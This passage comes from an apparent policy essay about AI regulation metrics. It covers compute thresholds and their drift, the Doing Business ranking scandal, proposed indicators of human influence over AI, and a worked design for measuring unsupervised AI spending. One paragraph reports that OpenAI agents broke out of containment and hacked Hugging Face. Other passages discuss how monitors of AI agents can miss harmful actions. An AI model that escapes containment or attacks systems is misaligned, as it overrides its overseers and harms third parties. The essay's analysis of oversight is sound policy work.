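The harder cases involve no obvious trick. A company might start training its models on a different prediction task, or change how it splits text into pieces, and either change could alter the loss. If the company had a sound technical reason for the change, auditors might disagree about whether it was gaming the limit.

### How far 10²⁶ slips in two years

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models every year, even if nobody tries to avoid it. LawAI cites research finding that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

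If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after n years a developer needs 10²⁶ / gⁿ operations to build what originally took 10²⁶.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

A developer who stays just under 10²⁶ operations can build a model that would have taken about six, nine or 3,600 times as many two years earlier.

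The highest estimate can't have held for long across all abilities. Over the three years since Biden's order, a 60-fold annual fall would reduce 10²⁶ operations to about 4.6 × 10²⁰, which a single A100 chip could perform in under three weeks. Such figures don't extend to small runs, partly because many improvements help only when a training run is large (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, one design change makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A gain measured on the largest models is therefore weak evidence of what a small laboratory can do.

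Even at the 3-fold rate, a legislature that lowered the threshold to keep up would have to cut it from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations over the same three years. At Clark's 2024 prices, that much compute would cost less than $4 million, compared with $104 million for 10²⁶. The law would soon cover developers the legislature had meant to spare, unless a second test, such as revenue, exempted them.

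Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold would be enough. If better pre-training were the only change, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time. But developers have added new stages of training, and nobody understands well how much capability each stage adds or how the stages interact. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. A correction for one generation of models could be wrong for the next.

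### Frontier models under the line

In the 4 December 2026 post that criticised limits on loss, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN notes in a LessWrong comment thread (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that the count includes the later stages of training, and quotes the company's remark that many models "used considerably less".

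The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed what this meant for regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argued that outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train Claude, that many recent gains came from algorithms, and that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI does more of the research. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could therefore miss powerful models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although it believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors and that the change could affect it more than most of them.

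This looks like drift, because a company avoiding the law would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold, and saving money on chips is reason enough to use less compute. But Anthropic knew its own figures and outsiders did not, because AI companies usually keep them secret. A regulator who learned that another company had trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could not tell from the number whether the company was trying to save money or avoid the law.

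California's law requires a transparency report for a new model only if that model's own compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so a Claude model below that threshold needs none, however capable it is. The laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January use the same threshold. A company that has trained one larger model still counts as a frontier developer, which limits the gap in coverage, but a rival that has never crossed the threshold would have no obligations. The EU's threshold would still cover any model above 10²⁵. Lowering the American threshold to match would offset about two years of drift at 3-fold a year, after which legislators would face the same question again.

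McCandlish also said that the compute threshold was why an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation. OpenAI agents had broken out of their containment and hacked the platform. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could have meant the harm done, because the law's definition of a reportable incident depends largely on injury, death or large-scale damage. A hack that injured nobody could fall outside that definition whatever the size of the model. Senator Wiener thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047 instead, but that bill had the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and a cost test as well, so if compute was the obstacle, it would have missed the incident too.

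On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make better algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

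Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. By his guess, one of them took 3 × 10²⁶, and if newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. His numbers are guesses, but he is right that Kaplan's figures show that the threshold misses some frontier models, not that the most dangerous abilities now take little compute. Barnett writes that if training became so efficient that a single consumer graphics chip could produce a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably be impossible. He considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

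### The ranking the World Bank abandoned

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, shows what can happen to a social indicator when governments care about it. The Bank scored up to 190 economies on matters such as the time and cost of starting a company or getting a building permit, and combined the scores into one ranking. The ranking was not binding, but politicians set targets for it, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation used some of the underlying figures in its scorecard. India rose from 142nd to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions. The Bank based India's scores only on Delhi and Mumbai, so a government that wanted a better rank had a reason to concentrate its reforms in those two cities.

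The scandal that ended the report came from inside the Bank. In August 2020 the Bank suspended publication because of data irregularities, and its review found that they affected four countries.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

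The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, which the Bank published on 16 September 2021, described pressure on staff from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, to improve China's position while the Bank was asking member states, including China, for more capital. Changes to a few data points added about one point to China's score out of 100 and raised China seven places in the ranking. The Bank discontinued *Doing Business* the day it published the report. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in post.

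Combining many scores into one ranking made the manipulation worthwhile. Countries in the middle of the table had almost equal scores, so a small change in the data moved a country many places. The Bank was also less independent of the countries it ranked than it appeared, because they were its shareholders.

Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores ten topics, such as taxation and labour, and reports separately on regulations, public services and how well both work in practice. The Bank publishes no overall ranking. The report combines expert opinions with surveys of firms, and the Bank releases the detailed data so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. Journalists can still average the scores into their own ranking, but the Bank's staff have no official rank to protect. The report may get less attention without a single ranking,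 because that was what made prime ministers care about its predecessor.

### Keeping a threshold useful

| Remedy | Gaming | Drift | Where lawmakers have adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the value | Little help | Yes | EU, by the Commission; California, by recommendation only |
| Replace or add metrics | Yes | Yes | EU, by the Commission; California, by recommendation only |
| Independent auditors | Yes | No | Illinois |
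| Several metrics at once | Depends on how the law combines them | Partly | EU; the three American states add company revenue |
| Secret tests | Yes | No | Not required by any of these laws |

The power to revise thresholds has been disputed in California from the start. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. To address opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors removed that power and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

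California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but only the Legislature can make those changes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures. The first recommendations are due less than a month after those figures were published.

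The section also directs the department to seek a definition that allows early determination, is simple and can be verified by outsiders. These criteria are close to the three considerations in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, so versions of those considerations are now in the law. They favour compute over capability tests, so a department that followed them closely would probably recommend a lower compute threshold before a different measure.

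According to Ziosi and colleagues, legislators hesitate to settle such questions because acting early may entrench a bad rule, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Delegating the decision to an agency shortens the wait and gives companies that would lose from a lower threshold fewer chances to lobby against it. The European Commission has this delegated power and can also supplement the indicators used alongside the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, included a power only to raise the threshold, which would have made drift worse. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the revised bill and two newer federal proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous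 ones. That design relies less on the threshold's exact value.

Changing a metric causes problems of its own, as *Doing Business* also shows. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because changes in method had moved its rank more than changes in business conditions had. Many Chileans suspected bias against their left-wing president, although Romer then said he had seen no sign of manipulation. Changes in method are less of a problem for a threshold than for a ranking, because a regulator doesn't need to compare one year with the next. Developers still need notice of a change, because a training run can take months to plan.

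Lawmakers are turning to auditors faster than to new metrics. Illinois will require annual audits. California recently enacted one law on independent organisations that verify AI safety and another that creates a register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement, dated 18 November, also recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors could confirm that a Claude model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but it would still fall below the American threshold, so they help with drift only if they also test what the model can do.

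Using several metrics can make gaming harder or easier, depending on how a law combines them. If a law covers models that exceed any one of three thresholds, a developer has to stay under all three to escape it, but if it covers only models that exceed all three, staying under one is enough. The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois work the second way, so they don't help cover capable models trained with little compute. The EU's list of criteria can cover such models. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, which would also cover them.

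A regulator could make its test harder to game by keeping the questions private, as METR does with most of its tasks. It can't do the same with the threshold that decides who must take the test, because developers need to know a rule to comply with it. A secret test can also hide mistakes and favouritism from outsiders, which is why the World Bank released its data for *Business Ready*.

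## Proposed indicators of human influence, tested on the same four features

No law yet relies on an indicator of human influence, so nobody has had a reason to game one. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen. Many come from Kulveit and colleagues, who named quantities worth tracking but gave no formulas. As with the deficit limit, an indicator counts as early if officials can learn its value before the decision it should guide, such as whether to let an AI system decide tax appeals.

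### Wages and AI income

Labour's share of national income is the part that people receive for working, including benefits. It has the longest record of any candidate indicator. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues cite around 60%, but that is a long-run average for the whole economy. The bureau's series covers only non-farm businesses, so it leaves out government, where pay makes up most of the measured income.

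Economists disagree about how to count the income of people who work for themselves. A self-employed plumber earns a single income from her labour and her van, and statisticians have to decide how much of it is pay for her labour. Suppose employees receive 54 of every 100 dollars of national income, companies and landlords 36, and the self-employed 10. Labour's share is 54% if none of the self-employed income counts as pay, 64% if all of it does, and 60% if statisticians split it in the same ratio as the other 90 dollars. The bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. In 2013, the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in the published figure to the way statisticians estimate this income.

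Another dispute is over how to count spending on research and software. Statisticians used to treat it as a running cost and now treat it as investment, which adds it to GDP. If pay is 60 out of a GDP of 100 and the change adds 5 to GDP, labour's share drops to 60/105, or 57%, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this accounting change explains the entire decline in labour's share in America. AI companies spend heavily on research and software, so their growth will probably lower labour's share further.

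A country's labour share can also be low for reasons unrelated to its citizens' influence. Ireland's is among the lowest in Europe, largely because multinational companies book profits there. The labour share is a single number that outsiders can recalculate from published accounts, but it comes out only after the quarter has ended, when employers have already replaced the workers. Business owners can also shift it a little by taking their pay as profit, which some already do to save tax.

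Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. They count software as capital, so an AI system's income shows up as profit for its developer or the company using it. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the change, because investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity use and jobs belong to different sets of statistics. It cites $252.3 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, about 0.2% of world output. That total, compiled at Stanford University, includes takeovers of existing companies, so it measures neither what AI produces nor what it earns.

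Even a perfect count of AI revenue could understate how much work AI had taken over. If a law firm replaced $1 million of salaries with a $100,000 AI subscription and kept its fees the same, the AI developer would gain $100,000 and the firm's owners would gain $900,000. An indicator based on developers' revenue would capture a tenth of the change. The cheaper AI becomes, the smaller its measured share for the same amount of replaced work.

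### Decisions and purchases without people

Influence depends on who decides as well as on who gets paid, so Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Companies hold the records, and no official survey collects them. Someone would have to define a major decision and settle when AI has made one. A board that approves a takeover after reading an AI system's recommendation has formally decided, even if no director could have argued against it. Employers can already escape New York City's hiring law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, and a company facing a limit on AI decisions could similarly ask a manager to approve each one.

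Unsupervised AI spending would be easier to measure, because banks and card companies record payments as they happen, but the total depends on what "unsupervised" means. Suppose a manager gives an AI purchasing agent a budget of $50,000, and it places 1,000 orders of $50 without asking her again. Unsupervised spending is zero if approving the budget counts as supervision, and $50,000 if somebody must approve each order. A company could choose whichever definition suited it unless a law fixed one.

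A newer index has values because it rates what AI could do, which doesn't require companies' records. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 work task descriptions from an American database, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. A task counts as partly delegable if an AI agent can carry out substantial steps from start to finish while a person does at least one essential step or checks the work. It counts as fully delegable if the person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

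In the index, 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks that people could at least partly delegate to AI agents, and 2.5% to tasks they could delegate completely. The first share ranges from 22.5% in low-income countries to 48.7% in high-income ones, because poorer countries have more physical jobs and the index assumes that agents have no bodies. In a blind check, human ratings of 300 tasks agreed closely with the models' ratings.

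This index does well on three of the four features. It is a single figure, it is available before an employer delegates anything, and the researchers have released their data and prompts so others can repeat the work. Its resistance to gaming is untested, because no law depends on it. It is also only an upper limit on delegation, because Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated what was technically feasible in October 2026, regardless of what employers did or the law allowed. Like training compute, it measures potential, so a society could score high while people kept control of every important decision.

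### Laws, courts and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a political indicator, on the reasoning that people cannot steer laws they don't understand. Legal texts are public, and anyone can calculate a score before a parliament votes. The best-known measure of readability, the Flesch score, uses only the lengths of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

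Higher scores mean easier texts. Florida already holds insurers to a version of this measure, requiring many policies to score at least 45. A policy with 30 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 41 and fails. If the insurer cuts the average sentence to 25 words and changes nothing else, the policy scores about 46 and passes, although customers may understand it no better.

Complexity has also been growing for reasons other than AI. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found in 2020 that American and German federal law had grown much larger and more complex over the previous two and a half decades, before AI systems could draft a statute. A simple law can also transfer more power than a complicated one. For example, a single sentence requiring an agency to follow an AI system's recommendations would get a good readability score.

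AI's role in courts, policy drafting and the security forces is harder to measure. A court administrator can list the AI tools that judges use, but the list doesn't show whether a judge used one to check a citation or copied out a sentence it suggested. Ministries rarely record which paragraphs of a bill began as AI text, and armies keep their use of AI secret.

Arms control has solved similar problems only where inspectors had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron radiation. No instrument can tell whether an officer decided to fire or merely confirmed a machine's choice.

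The same paper describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to notify his superiors, but he judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The rate at which officers overruled the system would have been close to zero in most years, but this one exception may have prevented a nuclear war. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not prove that the human role is unimportant.

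### Whether policy follows voters

The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, another of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, comes closest to what human influence means. Political scientists already have a way to study it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared opinion polls with what the US government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent Americans supported and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. After they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the rate stayed near 30% however many people on average incomes were in favour.

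Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. The two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, and on the other 185 the affluent got the policy they wanted only 53% of the time. Ordinary people therefore often got the policy they wanted. But a government can match public opinion by coincidence, or because richer people share it, so only a link between changes in opinion and changes in policy would be evidence of influence.

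This indicator is slow. Gilens allowed up to four years after each poll for the government to act, so a figure for 2026 would not be final until 2030. Outsiders can check it, since polls and laws are public, although they may disagree about which questions to include. A government could also raise its score by persuading people to want what it had already decided.

### What people read and whom they ask

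Kulveit and colleagues also suggest cultural indicators, such as the share of popular content made mainly by people and how common it is for people to have close relationships with AI systems. Online platforms hold most of the viewing figures, but they can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and many texts are written by both.

AI companies have better data on how individuals use their products. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which an exchange risks leaving the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions and seemed to follow them word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in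 a thousand. In a separate set of user feedback, the problem became more common over time, but the researchers could not establish why.

The rate is a single figure that a company can calculate soon after people use its product, but outsiders can't repeat the count without reading private conversations. The rate also describes individuals, and a country's citizens could all think for themselves while their government ignored them.

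### Anthropic's September figures

AI companies may be the first institutions to hand much of their own work to AI, so their internal numbers could give early evidence of how delegation proceeds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute.

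The figure that drew the most attention is in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company counts work as led by AI, rather than done in collaboration with people, when AI makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take. The Decoder has reported that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Both figures can be right, because an engineer who decides what to build and rejects poor versions still leads the work even if Claude types every line.

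Anthropic's oversight measure concerns whether people can monitor and stop what AI agents do on the company's systems. Agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, as Wheatley notes, so nobody can read everything they do. A useful figure would have to combine the share of actions a monitor examines with how well it recognises harmful ones. A monitor that examines 95% of actions and recognises 60% of the harmful ones it examines would catch only 57% of all harmful actions, but a company that reported only the share examined could truthfully publish 95%.

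Anthropic devised the definitions and holds the logs. It plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside review by METR the same autumn, in which a team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

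The public can't retrace most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is better than the company's word alone, but a regulator that wanted to base a duty on the figure would need to see the evidence.

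### Formal scales of agency and power

Theorists have tried to define human influence directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents effective human agency as a number from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence. The paper describes this interval as an orientation rather than a calibrated scale. Nobody could currently say whether a country scores 0.6 or 0.7, or what institutional change would move it from one to the other.

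Their account is more useful for distinguishing a loss of agency from a permanent loss. A society that scores 0.3 might still have a realistic way to recover it, for instance through working courts and elections, while one that scores 0.5 might have none. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add a second quantity, the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency after a harmful process has begun. This probability can't be inferred from a single measurement of the first quantity, and it matters more than the first if disempowerment is hard to reverse.

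Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do give a formula. They designed it as a goal for AI systems, which would choose actions that preserve people's power. Earlier researchers had measured empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals a person could attain. With their suggested setting, one person's power in bits is

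I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

where each C is the person's chance of attaining one possible goal, reduced a little if it takes a long time. Somebody who can certainly attain any of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. A goal with a 50% chance adds only 0.25, so one certain goal and 12 coin-toss goals also give 1 + 3 = 4, and 2 bits.

The formula covers goals a person might have, regardless of what she currently wants, so an AI system would not raise her score by persuading her to want less. Satisfaction surveys and opinion polls are vulnerable to this kind of persuasion.

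To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a sum that gives little weight to the powerful. With one parameter set to 1 for simplicity, it is

P = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of −log₂ (¼ + ¼), or 1. If one of them loses half her goals, she falls to 1 bit and her term in the sum rises to ½, so the combined score stays below 1 however powerful the other person becomes. With an ordinary average, a large enough gain for the other person would make up for her loss.

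The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a model of the world that predicts which of them each person could achieve. Heitzig and Potham leave practical estimation to a companion paper. Outsiders could check the arithmetic but would argue about the model, and whoever built the model could change the result. A person's chances of achieving the goals also depend on how the AI system behaves, so someone who relied entirely on an AI that did what they asked could score highly. Their long-term version counts future losses of power, but only those that the model predicts.

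Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers proxies that an institution could collect now, including how often officials challenge AI recommendations, how much longer people take than AI to decide, and how long policy experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention. Personnel offices already have the last figure, though experts leave for many reasons.

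Sahoo also simulates how human capacity might decay. In the model, an institution's yearly loss of capacity is 8% multiplied by the share of decisions it delegates, plus another 9% if its staff do not use their skills. An institution that delegates half of its decisions and whose staff do not use their skills loses 13% a year, so its capacity halves in about five years. Without countermeasures, the simulated loss becomes irreversible after about 18 years. The rates come from studies of outsourcing and individual skills, some of which measured monthly losses, so the dates depend on assumptions and are not a forecast.

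### Delegation or displacement

Most of these proposed indicators measure how much people do, which is a doubtful guide to how much they control. A train passenger chooses the destination without driving the train. If people hand over work they dislike and still get the results they want, their share of the work falls while their influence may grow. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful AI from harmful displacement as their first research question, but do not answer it.

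A high human share can be equally misleading. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an algorithm. Doctors had formally made every decision but, according to the report, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

Two hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 benefit claims a month. In the first, AI decides 9,000, but anyone it refuses can appeal to an official, who studies the case and reverses three refusals in ten. In the second, officials sign each of the 10,000 decisions within seconds and never change one. The human share of decisions is 10% in the first office and 100% in the second, yet human judgement affects more outcomes in the first.

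One reply is to measure what people can change. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that meaningful agency requires the practical ability to set objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works, but not supervision of every action. On this view, an indicator should measure how often people object, how often their objections succeed, and how long an institution would need to take a task back from AI.

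These figures are also ambiguous. Officials may challenge fewer recommendations because the AI has improved or because they have given up. Sahoo warns that a formal right to object can make matters worse if it makes AI decisions look legitimate while almost no objection succeeds. Testers could distinguish between a better AI and officials who have given up by planting errors, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. If officials caught 90 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 the next, their ability to check would have declined, whether or not the AI had improved. The test would not show whether officials could change the system's goals.

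Kulveit and colleagues also provide an argument for measuring raw shares of work, which is that people have influence partly because institutions cannot run without them. If the officials in the second office went on strike, no claims would be paid, while the first office could still make 90% of its decisions. The second office's staff exercise less judgement but have more bargaining power. A share of work measures that bargaining power, and a record of successful objections measures control, so an indicator that used only one of them could miss a large loss of the other.

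### Whose influence counts

A single figure for human influence also doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. If a handful of company owners directed every AI system, people would still control 100% of decisions, but almost everyone would be powerless. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale leaves open how influence is distributed. Kulveit and colleagues treat the concentration of power among a few people and the transfer of power to AI as separate dangers, and a single figure would show only the transfer to AI.

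Anthropic's 26% figure can be a warning that insiders are losing control, but it is not evidence of how much influence voters have. The company's own employees lead the other 74% of its research, and if that share rose to 100%, the public would have no more say over the company's plans than before. Labour's share has a similar limit, because it can stay steady while a few highly paid people gain and most workers lose.

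Statisticians could respond by publishing separate figures for different groups, as Gilens and Page did for affluent and average Americans. They could also use a sum like Heitzig and Potham's, which gives almost no weight to the most powerful. People will dispute the judgement about fairness behind either choice, just as they dispute the weights in a development index. An unweighted total also involves such a judgement, since it lets a billionaire's gain in power offset everyone else's losses.

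### The candidates compared

The candidate indicators that are easiest to use are the least closely tied to human influence. Readability scores and the delegability index are early, public and easy to calculate, but people could lose influence without either number changing. The indicators most closely tied to influence are slow, or depend on records controlled by the institution being examined. The table rates each candidate as researchers have proposed or measured it so far.

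| Candidate | Known early? | One figure? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Link to human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | No, after each quarter | Yes | Yes, but methods disputed | Partly | Loose |
| AI's share of GDP | No | Yes, if defined | No accounts exist | Partly | Loose |
| Major company decisions made by AI | No | Yes | No, companies hold the records | No | Fairly close |
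| Unsupervised AI spending | Almost at once | Yes | Banks could | No, one approval may cover many purchases | Loose |
| Delegability of work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Potential only |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, before the vote | Yes | Yes | No | Loose |
| AI in courts, drafting and security forces | Planned uses only | No | Partly in courts, hardly in armies | No | Fairly close |
| Policy following voters' wishes | No, up to four years late | Yes | Yes | Partly | Close |
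| Human share of popular content | No | Yes | No, authorship unclear | No | Loose |
| Situational disempowerment of AI users | Soon after use | Yes, a rate | No, conversations are private | Untested | Individuals only |
| AI-led share of AI research | During the work | Yes | Only with the company's consent | No | Employees only |
| Oversight of AI agents | During the work | Coverage and skill both needed | Only with the company's consent | Partly | Employees only |
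| Effective human agency, 0 to 1 | No method yet | Yes | No | Untested | Close by definition |
| Power as attainable goals | In theory, from a model | Yes | Arithmetic only | Depends on who builds the model | Close in theory |
| Challenges to AI recommendations | During the work | Yes | With access to records | No, unless testers plant errors | Fairly close |

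## A worked design for an indicator of human influence

Unsupervised AI spending is among the easier of Kulveit and colleagues' suggested indicators to turn into a legal rule. The design below illustrates such a rule with an imaginary company and invented figures. It is not an existing proposal.

The indicator is the share of an organisation's spending that AI systems start and no person approves:

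share = (S − A) / T

T is the total the organisation pays to its staff and to outsiders in a year. S is the part of T that AI systems initiate, and A is the part of S that a person approves. As in merger law, a simple early filter picks out the companies that need closer examination.

### Authority that companies hand over in advance

The filter uses delegated authority, the most that a company's AI systems could spend in a year under the permissions it has given them. A regulator can work this out before the systems make any payments, from spending limits on bank and card accounts, settings in purchasing software, and contracts that let a supplier's AI system order goods for the company.

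| AI system | Limit | Most it could spend in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | $25 million a month | $300 million |
| Advertising agent | $1.5 million a week | $78 million |
| Cloud-computing agent | $3.5 million a month | $42 million |
| Total | | $420 million |

The total is 21% of the $2,000 million the company paid out last year. Suppose the law requires any company above 8% to calculate its actual share, and imposes duties if that share exceeds 10%. AI systems can't spend more than their limits allow, so a company below 8% could exceed 10% only if its total spending fell by more than a fifth. The 8% filter therefore misses almost no company that reports its permissions honestly, which a compute threshold can't guarantee.

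The filter catches companies whose AI systems use little of their authority, much as air pollution law assumes that a factory runs all year. A company can get below 8% by lowering its AI systems' spending limits, which also reduces the power it has handed over, but it would have to file again before raising them. An AI system with no limit would count as able to spend the company's whole budget. The filter counts spending that needs a person's approval, because otherwise a company could avoid the second stage by adding an approval button.

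Payment companies are starting to put such permissions into a standard form. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, includes a "Human Not Present" mode, in which the user signs a set of constraints in advance and the agent makes purchases that fit them. In October 2026 EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, proposed a wider framework that would let the parties to a payment register and look up what a consumer had authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The proposal is a technical consultation, and nobody has to adopt it (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*).

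### The same company at 6% and at 13.5%

During the year, the company pays out $2,000 million. AI systems start $300 million of this, and employees approve $180 million of that. The unapproved $120 million is 6% of the total, so the company is exempt.

Its logs then show that approvals covering $150 million took less than ten seconds each. If the law ignores those approvals, only $30 million counts as approved, and the unapproved part rises to $270 million, or 13.5%. The company then has to meet the duties, although it has not changed how it works.

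| What counts as approval | Approved | Not approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager set the budget in advance | $300 million | $0 | 0% |
| An employee approved the payment | $180 million | $120 million | 6% |
| An employee took at least ten seconds to approve it | $30 million | $270 million | 13.5% |
| No approval counts | $0 | $300 million | 15% |

The company crosses the 10% trigger, and loses its exemption, only if the law's definition excludes more than $80 million of its approvals.

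The word "start" also needs a definition. Otherwise, a payment that an AI system had prepared could count as started by a human because an employee pressed a button. In this design, an AI system starts a payment if it chooses the recipient or the amount. A standing order for rent would not count, because a person fixed both. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly treats a business's choice of which payment cards to accept as a human decision, even though a machine then rejects the other cards.

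### What the law already requires of a human reviewer

EU law already attaches large consequences to whether a person took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, mainly for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair thought a person should have reviewed the decisions first.

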